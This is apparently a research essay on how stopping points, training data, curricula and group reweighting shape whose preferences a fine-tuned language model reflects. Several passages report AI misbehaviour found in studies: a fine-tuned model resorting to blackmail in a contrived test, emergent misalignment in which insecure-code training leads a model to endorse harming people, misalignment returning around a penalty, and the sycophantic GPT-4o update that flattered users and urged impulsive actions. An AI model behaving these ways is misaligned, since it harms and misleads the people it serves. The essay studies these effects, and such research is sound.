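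Karouzos and colleagues measured losses of diversity and found a similar difference between the same two model lines. Which stage matters most seems to depend on the data and method used at each stage, so "supervised fine-tuning sets the values" is too strong as a general rule.

### Changing the answers while keeping the prompts

A follow-up post by Google DeepMind's team gives more direct evidence that the data matters. The team fine-tuned versions of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's supervised fine-tuning data, but with different answers. One version used the original answers, and the others used new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

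After supervised fine-tuning, Gemini had some odd traits that Olmo didn't, such as doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both traits persisted when the model trained on Gemini's answers but not when it trained on Olmo's. The prompts and the starting model were the same, so the answers must have made the difference.

The share of Gemini answers also mattered, but its effect differed by trait. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, confusion about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Blackmail needed a smaller share, and increased when the team added Gemini's answers to just 89 refusal prompts out of 10,000. So a group that supplies less than 1% of the examples can sometimes visibly affect behaviour, even on questions quite unlike the ones it answered.

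Small subsets of the data could also control a trait. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts produced the confusion, and replacing only those answers with Olmo's removed it. But dropping those prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect, apparently because Gemini's remaining answers were enough to teach the trait.

Filtering a dataset may not make it neutral. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes an attempt to create a starting model that supervised fine-tuning hadn't already pushed towards particular values. The researchers sampled 50,000 public training examples, removed any that an AI judge considered relevant to at least one of 66 values, and trained on 19,748 of the rest. The resulting model may well be closer to neutral than an ordinary one, but if the remaining answers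 come from a model with strong leanings, it could still learn some of them.

The teacher model's influence also makes it harder to tell which training stage sets a model's values. If one model learns a preference through reinforcement learning and then generates training answers for the next, the next model can pick up that preference during supervised fine-tuning. A researcher comparing the next model's training stages would attribute the preference to supervised fine-tuning, although it began in the earlier model's reinforcement learning.

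These experiments suggest that, after the first few hundred steps, a model's average stance often depends more on the training stage and its data than on the number of steps. A developer who wants Llama-3-3B to be less neutral about immigration would gain more by replacing WildChat than by choosing a different checkpoint from the same run. The number of steps may still matter a lot for properties that the average stance doesn't measure, such as the ability to take the other side on request, which kept declining in the experiments by Dierking and colleagues.

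### Misalignment that appears after the task

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first reported it in 2025, after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it expressed a willingness to harm people in conversations that weren't about programming. The training data contained no such statements.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the point in training at which models become misaligned. They trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code for one epoch, and matching versions on secure code. At each checkpoint, both versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one.

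With two random seeds per model, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times, and three other models did so once. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein call the last checkpoint without a significant difference "safe".

| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
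| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. In five of the seven runs, stopping there avoided measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. This checkpoint came late relative to task learning, but it could still be early in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 learned to write insecure code so quickly that it passed its last safe checkpoint a fifth of the way through.

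OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment used a learning rate of 3% of the default instead of stopping early. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. In the linear model, lowering the learning rate for a fixed number of steps has the same effect as stopping early, so the learning-rate and early-stopping results support each other.

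Stopping training early didn't always prevent the misalignment from forming. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the models system prompts designed to bring it out. Under several of these prompts, between 43% and 48% of the early-stopped Qwen3-235B's answers were misaligned, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the 21% to 27% of the version trained on secure code. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed much closer to its secure-code version under a prompt that told it to be evil. So a trait can be absent from a checkpoint's ordinary answers and still be easy to bring out. The same could be true of a minority preference that the model seems not to have learned yet.

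### A late onset or a gradual rise

The pattern changed when the training data was closer to the test. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned. On average, the last safe checkpoint came after only 38.6% of the eventual fall in training loss, and no model was still safe at 90%. Bad medical advice is itself harmful, so a model can hardly learn to give it without scoring worse on questions about harming people.

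Part of the contrast may come from how the two results were measured. The 93% for code is a share of task performance, while the 38.6% for medicine is a share of the fall in loss. Performance can level off while loss is still falling. A model that goes from 93% to 99% confidence in the right answer gains no accuracy, but its loss on that answer drops from about 0.07 to 0.01. A trait that grows as loss falls can therefore seem to appear after the model has learned the task.

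*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the fall in training loss in most of the combinations of model and dataset tested. If this pattern holds, each halving of the loss adds a similar amount of misalignment, and misalignment has no obvious starting point. The researchers also tried several learning-rate schedules on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. None produced a model that learned the data equally well and was clearly better aligned.

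The test for a safe checkpoint could make a gradual rise in misalignment look sudden. Schreiber and Goldstein treat a checkpoint as safe if the difference has a p-value of 0.05 or more, so a small increase could pass if it didn't show clearly in their sample of 720 completions per model. They also picked the latest checkpoint that passed, which favours checkpoints that passed by luck. Their curve for one DeepSeek run does show a sharp drop in alignment after step 8, so a real late onset seems likely in at least that case.

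Longer training can also bring back a trait that a developer has suppressed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 internal features that control misaligned behaviour in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and added a penalty that stopped fine-tuning from strengthening them. After one epoch of training on bad financial advice, 40% of the ordinary model's answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent.

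Misalignment gradually returned with more epochs of training, even under strong penalties. It also returned when all the layers after the penalised one were frozen, so changes to those layers weren't needed to get around the penalty. A search of the retrained model found new features that could also produce misalignment, and penalising those as well kept the misalignment rate lower. Most likely, the model had learned another way to produce the same behaviour.

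In that experiment, fitting the bad advice still pushed the model towards misalignment, so more training kept restoring the misalignment that the penalty had removed. A minority preference could come back late in training in the same way if the comparisons still reward it and the prompt shows when it applies. When the context is hidden, the majority's comparisons cancel that reward, so the preferences are averaged and longer training does not bring the minority's back.

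### Whether the same rule would drop a wanted trait

A rule that stops training before misalignment appears can also stop training before the model has learned a rare preference. Neither score in Schreiber and Goldstein's rule would reveal this, because the task score depends mostly on common examples and the misalignment test covers harm, deception and power.

In the earlier example with shares of 95% and 5%, a linear model with equally strong features has learned 93% of the combined pattern, weighted by share, at $t \approx 3.7$. By then it has learned about 97% of the majority's pattern and 17% of the minority's. Lowering the learning rate wouldn't help the minority, because it slows the learning of both patterns by the same factor.

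A model can learn a wanted trait early even when it learns an unwanted one late. Emergent misalignment spreads from the training examples to questions they don't cover, while a minority's preference is in the examples themselves. When the model learns that preference depends on the minority's share of the data, how separable the preference is, and how far the pretrained model already leans towards it. Some minorities do best at an early checkpoint, as in the linear model that Jain and colleagues analysed, and the same rule could benefit them.

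Suppressing the unwanted trait directly with a penalty, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, would in principle let a developer train for longer and give the model time to learn the rare preference. This option is limited because, in their results, the suppressed trait also returns as training continues. The penalty could still allow some extra epochs, but whether those are enough depends on how slowly the model learns the preference.

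To find out whether one checkpoint can both reflect the minority's values well and avoid misalignment, a developer would need a held-out score for the minority at every checkpoint, alongside the task score and the misalignment test. If the minority's score levels off before misalignment appears, one checkpoint can satisfy both aims. If it is still rising when the model first fails the misalignment test, every checkpoint in that run falls short on at least one aim, and the developer would have to change the data or the objective.

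## How developers decide when to stop

Few developers seem to measure separately how well a model learns a minority's values. In published training recipes, they usually either fix the number of epochs in advance or compare several checkpoints on a set of benchmarks and keep the one with the best overall result. Someone on the team often reads a sample of answers before the final choice.

These recipes are observational evidence. They show what developers did, but not how the same model would have turned out if training had stopped earlier or later. They also come only from developers willing to publish them. *Tülu 3* (2024), which documents one fully open recipe, describes the data and recipes as the most important and least transparent part of post-training.

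### Two early recipes that set held-out loss aside

OpenAI gave InstructGPT, an early language model tuned on human comparisons, 16 epochs of supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the model was overfitting by held-out loss after the first epoch, but longer training still improved its reward-model score and human ratings. OpenAI therefore used the reward-model score on held-out prompts, instead of the loss, to choose the final supervised model.

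Loss and ratings can diverge like this because the loss depends on the probability of one particular answer to each prompt. A model can get worse at predicting an annotator's exact words while writing answers that people like more.

Choosing a stopping point by reward-model score brings in the preferences of the people whose judgments trained the reward model. For InstructGPT, these were about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had screened partly for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model had to average over many disagreements. To test whether the scores would carry over to other people, the researchers split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and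 those of contractors in the excluded group with 69.6% accuracy. The small drop suggests that the scores carry over fairly well to other contractors from the same pool, but the test didn't cover people whom the hiring or screening missed.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a Llama model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples for 15 epochs. Perplexity on held-out text didn't correlate with the quality of the model's answers, so they picked checkpoints by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. With batches of 32, that range runs from about step 156 to step 313, so the latest checkpoint they could pick had trained for about twice as long as the earliest.

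The researchers had written those 50 prompts themselves, drawing on their own interests and those of their friends. A sample that small can miss a group of users. If 5% of future users ask a certain kind of question, 50 random prompts will include two or three on average, but there is an 8% chance they include none. The risk is probably higher when one team writes all the prompts.

Still, the team's taste doesn't seem to have been unusual. In a separate check, Zhou and colleagues agreed with crowd workers about which answers were better 81% of the time, almost as often as the crowd workers agreed with each other (82%).

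### Recent recipes

Many recent recipes use only one or two epochs. For *SmolLM2* (2025), developers ran two epochs of supervised fine-tuning and two of DPO. They tried several preference datasets and kept UltraFeedback because it improved benchmark scores most consistently.

*HelpSteer3* (2025) describes models that comment on answers and edit them. The developers trained each supervised model and the reward model for at most one epoch, saved checkpoints frequently, and looked for the one that did best on a random held-out sample. The feedback model did best at step 1,400 of 1,858. Keeping that checkpoint leaves about a quarter of the training examples unused. If the examples are in random order, every group loses about a quarter of its data, which matters more for a small group because it has fewer examples to begin with.

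The developers of Olmo 3, the open model family whose answers Karouzos and colleagues tested for diversity, trained for two epochs of supervised fine-tuning and one of DPO. They tried several learning rates, compared the results on a suite of benchmarks, and then gave the best candidates what they called a "vibe test", a series of questions to see how they behaved (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

| Recipe | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Basis for the choice |
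|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 16 epochs | Reward model, then PPO | Reward-model score (supervised stage) |
| LIMA | 15 epochs, keeping a checkpoint from 5 to 10 | None | Reading answers to 50 prompts |
| *SmolLM2* | 2 epochs | DPO, 2 epochs | Fixed length, with data chosen by benchmark scores |
| *HelpSteer3* | 1 epoch | Reward model for 1 epoch, then reinforcement learning | Best held-out result |
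| *Olmo 3* | 2 epochs | DPO, 1 epoch | Benchmark scores, then vibe tests |

None of these rules uses a score for a particular group of people. The trend towards short runs has exceptions. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint trained for nine epochs with supervised fine-tuning.

Some final training stages don't involve preferences. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which the developers chose partly to avoid the noise of a reward model. Training longer this way can't teach the model what a minority of annotators prefers, although it might still change how the model answers contested questions.

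Other developers average the weights of several checkpoints instead of choosing one. *EngGPT2* (2026) combined checkpoints from along the preference-training run and compared several weightings. In the linear model from earlier, averaging the weights also averages the progress. If the model has learned 20% of a minority's pattern at one checkpoint and 60% at a later one, an equal average of the two has learned 40%. The developer still has to decide how much the later checkpoint should count, and if they decide by overall performance, the minority's progress again has little effect on the choice.

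The language of the test prompts can also determine whose preferences count. The developers of Command A merged several specialised models, then "polished" the result to improve its style and its fit with human preferences. According to *Command A* (2025), they tracked polishing by having a pool of language models compare the merged model's answers with GPT-4o's, on English prompts only. A preference common only among people who write in other languages could hardly have affected the results.

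### Tasks that peak at different times

*Olmo 3* gives unusually direct evidence that no single stopping point is best for every task. The developers controlled the length of DPO by varying the amount of preference data, since the size of the dataset sets the number of steps in a one-epoch run. Scores on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges chat answers, and on a set of logic puzzles rose until the dataset reached about 75,000 to 100,000 comparisons, then levelled off or fell. Scores on a mathematics competition were still rising when the other two began to fall. The developers settled on a compromise between the tasks.

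A similar trade-off appeared when they extended reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model:

| Benchmark | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Safety | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval) | 74.2 | 69.1 |

AlpacaEval scores typically vary by about 1.2 points between repeated evaluations of the same model, so the five-point drop probably isn't noise. The drop returned the model to the chat score it had after supervised fine-tuning. The developers ended the run at 2,300 steps because of limited compute, although performance was still improving overall. The compute limit therefore partly determined the finished model's balance between chat and mathematics.

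A model's fit to different groups' values could peak at different points in training, just as its performance on different tasks does. The developers could see the trade-off between tasks only because they scored each task separately.

### Choosing by the average

Suppose a developer has to choose between two checkpoints and has separate scores for a majority that makes up 90% of the held-out data and a minority that makes up the other 10%.

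| Checkpoint | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 76.0 |
| B | 78 | 56 | 75.8 |

A developer who chooses by average score keeps A, while one who chooses by the worst-off group's score keeps B, where the minority scores 16 points higher and the majority 2 points lower. With the same loss to the majority, B would have the higher average only if the minority gained more than 18 points.

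A developer could rationally choose A. If the scores are percentages of people who get the answer they prefer, A satisfies 760 of every 1,000 people and B satisfies 758. The worst-group rule also has a serious drawback, because it would select a checkpoint that scores 58 for the majority and 57 for the minority over either A or B. A developer could avoid both extremes by considering only checkpoints within, say, half a point of the best average and choosing the one that scores highest for the minority, which here is B.

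The half-point tolerance sacrifices almost nothing, because the 0.2-point gap between the averages is too small to measure reliably. With 1,000 held-out comparisons, each average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The minority's score comes from only 100 comparisons, and its 16-point gain has a standard error of about 7 points if the two scores are independent. That gain is more likely to be real than the gap between the averages, though a careful developer would also check neighbouring checkpoints.

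Developers have this choice only if the model can serve both groups. Under hidden context, if the two groups disagree about every held-out comparison, their scores always add up to 100. A checkpoint that scores 78 for the majority then scores 22 for the minority, and developers can't find one that scores 56 for the minority as well with any selection rule.

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a model on several sources of data in turn and selects a checkpoint separately for each. At each stage, it keeps the checkpoint that moved towards the preferred answer on the largest share of held-out comparisons from the current source. If each source were a group of annotators, every group would get its own stopping point. But this rule doesn't retest the earlier sources, so a later stage could undo an earlier group's gains without affecting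 the score.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

Developers also have to decide how much weight to give an overall rating when they choose whether to release a model. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

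OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Results on the company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on the account, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to follow the automated tests and A/B tests over the expert testers.

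OpenAI was deciding whether to release a finished update, so this case concerns selection rather than the order in which a model learns. Nothing in its account suggests that a shorter or longer training run would have solved the problem. The testers were specialists trying to judge the model on behalf of all users, not a minority of those users.

But the case does show how an overall rating can hide a fault. User ratings influenced the release, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also served as a new reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A test that relies on the same kind of approval as the training reward is a poor way to catch a model that has learned to seek approval.

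OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also acknowledged that one default personality couldn't suit every preference among 500 million weekly users.

### Whether stopping is a choice about representation

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that a model's design contributes to its bias as well as its data. Standard training objectives reward average accuracy and leave fairness out, so how a model treats rare groups depends on design choices that developers make for other reasons. She counts training length among those choices. She writes that networks learn difficult and underrepresented features later, so early stopping systematically affects one part of the data more than the rest.

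Her evidence is weaker for early stopping than for model compression and for privacy methods that add noise to training. For those two, she cites measured harm to particular groups, such as lower accuracy on darker-skinned faces. For early stopping, she infers the harm from the order in which networks learn, and that order doesn't always put the minority last. In some of the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the minority did better early in training, so training longer to help it would have made its results worse.

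It is also unclear whether an unexamined default counts as a choice. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, distinguishes where bias enters a system from who is responsible for it, and identifies data gathering, algorithm design and model building as possible sources. On that distinction, a stopping rule can favour the majority even if the developer never meant it to. How much blame the developer deserves probably depends on how easily they could have checked for this.

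The main reply to Hooker is that when developers stop training may matter much less than which data and annotators they choose. Some evidence supports this. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares the results of training one supervised model, SmolLM-3-3B, with DPO on several preference datasets. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the model scored 52.1 before DPO, 60.3 after training on one dataset and 49.2 after training on another.

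Some choices about data also concern values directly. *Olmo 3* lists "Chinese political values" in a model's reasoning as one reason for filtering out training examples. For the reasoning models' preference data, the developers always labelled the answer from a model with 32 billion weights as better than that from a model with 0.6 billion. No human annotator judged those pairs, so a model cannot learn the preferences of a minority of annotators from them at any checkpoint.

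The reply therefore seems right that the data and the pretrained model set the limits, since a developer can't select a checkpoint that reflects a preference missing from both. Within those limits, though, the choice of when to stop can matter a great deal. On the CelebA photographs, early stopping lowered the worst-off group's accuracy by 16 points with the same data and almost the same average accuracy. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 raised its instruction-following score by 20 points, more than the 11-point gap between those two preference datasets on TruthfulQA. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks and models differ, and neither result measures whose preferences a language model reflects. Nobody seems to have measured the effects of stopping time and of annotator choice on the same groups in the same model.

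Hooker grants that harm comes from data and design together, but she argues that changing the design is often easier, because fixing the data requires knowing in advance which groups matter and labelling every example. Her argument applies well to checkpoint selection, because a developer who has already saved the checkpoints needs group labels only for the held-out comparisons. Scoring each group separately at every checkpoint would still take extra compute. The Olmo 3 team already used between 10% and 20% of their compute on evaluation while developing their recipe on 7-billion-weight models.

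## Trials of changing the order or the weighting

Separate scores for each group would show a developer that the model fits a minority's preferences less well, but not why. Changing the training is one way to find out. If the model only learns those preferences late, showing the minority's examples earlier, weighting them more heavily or training for longer should all help. If the objective averages those preferences away, order and length shouldn't matter much, and the developer needs a different objective or more information in the prompt.

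A fair trial keeps the number of training steps fixed, because extra training could otherwise explain any gain. Few trials involve real groups of people, so much of the evidence comes from images, simulated users, and objectives such as helpfulness.

### Showing easy examples first

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave a formal definition of training on easy examples before hard ones. At stage $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, the model trains on the distribution

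$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the full dataset and $W_\lambda(z)$ is the weight on example $z$. The weights favour easy examples at first, never fall, and all equal 1 at the end. A curriculum in this sense therefore always finishes with ordinary training on all the data.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It began with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes. Training lasted at most 256 epochs with or without this curriculum, and test error was lowest when the switch came halfway. A network trained on both sets mixed together did worse, so the gain didn't come only from extra examples.

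Ending training on the ordinary objective limits what a curriculum can change. *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2019) proves that under mild conditions an ideal curriculum does not change the best possible solution. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) solves a simple model trained on a stream of new examples, in which a curriculum speeds up learning but has little effect on final performance. Under hidden context, a developer could show all of the 30% minority's comparisons first, but once training returned to the full dataset, the reward gap would still move towards 0.85 in the majority's favour.

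The order in which a network learns examples can also differ from the order in which a developer shows them. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) trained more than 25,000 models and measured both. Networks learned examples in much the same order whether they saw easy examples first or a random sequence, but showing hard examples first changed that order. At the standard training length, no ordering helped. Showing easy examples first helped when training lasted only 1,760 or 352 steps, or when some labels were wrong. With wrong labels, the best schedules skipped the noisy data.

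Preference training is often about that short, so curricula could well matter. But when training steps are limited, a curriculum uses more of them on easy examples. If a minority's comparisons count as hard, average performance may improve because the model trains on fewer of them. Skipping noisy data carries the same risk, since a minority's sincere choices can look like label noise.

### Curricula for preference training

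*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides the comparisons into nine groups by difficulty and runs DPO on each in turn. Its control uses the same stages but assigns comparisons to them at random. The average score was 8.15 for ordinary DPO, 8.08 for the random stages, 8.28 for ordering by one measure of difficulty, and 8.48 when a second measure was added. The order itself therefore helped, but ordering by one measure gained only 0.13 over ordinary DPO.

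A curriculum can also help just by leaving out bad data. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested this in pretraining by shuffling the data that its best curriculum checkpoints had trained on. The shuffled data beat a random sample of the whole dataset, and the same data in its curriculum order did better still, so both selection and order contributed.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, ordered UltraFeedback by the gap between the ratings that an AI judge had given the two answers. DPO worked better when it started with large gaps than when the order was random. For the 7,387 comparisons with the smallest gaps, they replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer, and this improved results further. (They call the method MixDPO, which is also the name of the unrelated work that reported margins by education level.)

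The second change alters the objective as well as the order, and it could be risky with human ratings. If 52% of people prefer one answer and 48% the other, the average ratings may be nearly equal. Supervised fine-tuning would then train the model towards the narrowly preferred answer, and nothing in the loss would push it back towards the other. Gao and colleagues' method of discarding difficult comparisons would at least not change the model's original balance between the two. Neither approach has results by group.

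The clearest evidence that training order can help badly served users comes from simulated robots. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave each simulated user a preferred way for the robot to move, such as a target speed, and fitted a separate reward model to that user's comparisons. Their method trains in stages and keeps every checkpoint. At each stage, it picks the worst-served of the users whom at least one checkpoint already serves tolerably well, then trains further from that checkpoint on that user's reward model. At the end, each user gets the checkpoint that their reward model scores highest.

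With 12 users, average satisfaction on the simplest task was 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the best existing method, and training took less than half as long as the fastest alternative. A random order with the same number of stages and budget per stage did worse on every task, so order mattered at a fixed training length, even though every user already had a reward model. The users whom ordinary training served worst gained the most. But each user could have a separate checkpoint, so the method avoids the compromise between users that is needed when only one model is released.

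### Forgetting what came first

Training on one group's comparisons after another's may undo the effects of the earlier stage. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tested this with pairs of objectives. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model with DPO on one objective for an epoch, then on the other, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. Accuracy here is the share of held-out comparisons on which training moved the model towards the preferred answer, so 50% means no overall change.

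| Dataset and objective | Trained first: after its own stage | Trained first: at the end | Trained second: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
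| UltraFeedback, instruction following | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Both orders use the same amount of training, so the last two columns isolate the effect of order. Objectives scored higher when trained second in six of the eight rows, but never by more than 3.8 points, and with one random seed per run, some of these differences may be due to chance. Training on both objectives instead of one often made a larger difference than the order did. Coherence reached 66% when the model trained on it alone, but ended between 57% and 60% in either order when the model trained on a second objective too. The UltraFeedback objectives didn't interfere with each other, because training on either one also improved the other.

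The gradients of the two objectives were almost at right angles, with average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. Bhandari and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that direct opposition wasn't the main cause of forgetting, and suggest drift or the loss of exposure to earlier data instead. However, noise from small batches pulls a measured cosine towards zero, so a weak, persistent conflict also seems possible.

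If two groups give opposite answers to the same questions, training on one group's answers would probably overwrite much more of what the model learned from the other, as happened with the flipped labels in Im and Li's experiment. Training on a minority's answers last might therefore help the minority and hurt the majority for a while, but it wouldn't give the model a way to serve both.

### Repeating the minority's examples

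Oversampling means showing a small group's examples more often. In the linear model with shares of 95% and 5%, repeating each minority example 19 times makes the model learn both groups' patterns at the same speed. If training stops at $t = 4.85$, as before, the model has learned 91% of each pattern. Ordinary training would have learned 99% of the majority's and 21.5% of the minority's, so the minority gains much more than the majority loses. With enough steps, ordinary training would reach the same final model, so oversampling changes only how fast the model learns each pattern.

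Under hidden context, the same technique changes the final model. If 30% of annotators prefer answer B and the developer repeats their comparisons $w$ times, the reward gap settles at

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3\,w}$$

Doubling the minority's comparisons shrinks the gap from 0.85 to 0.15. Tripling them makes it −0.25, and the reward model then ranks B first for everyone, which puts the majority in the position the minority was in before. No amount of training with the original weights would produce that ranking.

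Some simple forms of rebalancing need only the class labels that a classifier is already trained on. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that discarding examples from large classes, or sampling all classes equally often, can improve accuracy for the worst-off group. Preference data has no equivalent labels to rebalance, since "preferred" and "rejected" are always equally common.

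### Using an early checkpoint to find neglected examples

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned early stopping into a way of finding the examples that need more weight. The method has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps, and list the training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model on all the data, repeating each listed example a fixed number of times.

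The first model's training has to stop early, because a model that fitted every training example would make no mistakes and the list would be empty. When training stops early, most of the model's mistakes are in the groups for which a shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land.

They tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy for the worst-off group rose by an average of 16.2 points, while overall accuracy fell by 4.2 points. This closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, without using group labels on the training data. It also beat a method that reselects the highest-loss examples in every batch.

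The comparison doesn't hold training length fixed, because the method trains two models and the repeated examples make each epoch of the second one longer. Extra steps alone probably don't explain the gain, since even the best stopping point did little for ordinary training in Sagawa and colleagues' search. The gain probably comes from changing which examples influence the model most.

Just Train Twice would work badly on preferences that depend on hidden context. In the 70/30 example, the first model would choose A every time, so the list would contain exactly the minority's comparisons. Counting each of them five times would give B 68% of the total weight, so the second model would favor B and neglect the majority.

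### Raising the weight of the worst-off group

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapted group DRO to preference training. The paper abbreviates its method to GRPO, which is also the abbreviation for Group Relative Policy Optimization, the unrelated reinforcement-learning method whose effects on entropy came up earlier.

The group-robust method adds the annotator's group to the prompt and keeps a weight $\alpha_g$ for each group. Every step then goes as follows:

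1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset. Call its group $g$ and the model's loss on it $\ell$.
2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \ell N/N_g)$, where $N_g/N$ is the group's share of the data and $\eta_\alpha$ is a small constant.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model, multiplying the comparison's gradient by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

A small group's comparisons come up less often, but dividing by the share makes each one count for more. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.7 and 0.3, and $\eta_\alpha$ is 0.01. After 100 steps, the worse-off group has about 60% of the weight on average. Its weight keeps growing as long as its loss is higher.

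Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small open model, with IPO as the underlying loss and survey answers from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Over five random seeds, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the worst-off country. The training curves for the two methods cover the same number of steps.

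The model performed worst for the second and fifth countries. If the numbering follows the order above, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. It was already behind on both before preference training, so the pretrained model's biases seem to explain the gap better than the countries' shares of the data. In simulations with two groups, weighting by group size alone was also not enough when one group's preferences were harder to learn.

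This trial is fairly good evidence that reweighting can help a group that the model fits poorly. Whether the gain came from faster learning or a different final compromise is less clear, because the model was given each person's country and might have fitted every country eventually. The paper warns that helping the worst-off group often lowers average performance, and that the method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally difficult. The trial treated each country's most popular answer as its preference, so a minority within a country had no influence.

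If the prompt didn't name the group, and two groups disagreed completely about A and B, the worst-group objective would instead make the model indifferent between them. The larger of the two groups' losses is lowest when the reward gap is zero, whether the split is 70/30 or 99/1.

### Aiming for the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the same principle to reinforcement learning. They first prove that a single reward model can't adequately represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Their method fits several reward models by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps: assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then refit each model to its own annotators. The language model is then trained on

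$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. This changes the objective, so any gain isn't just a matter of speed.

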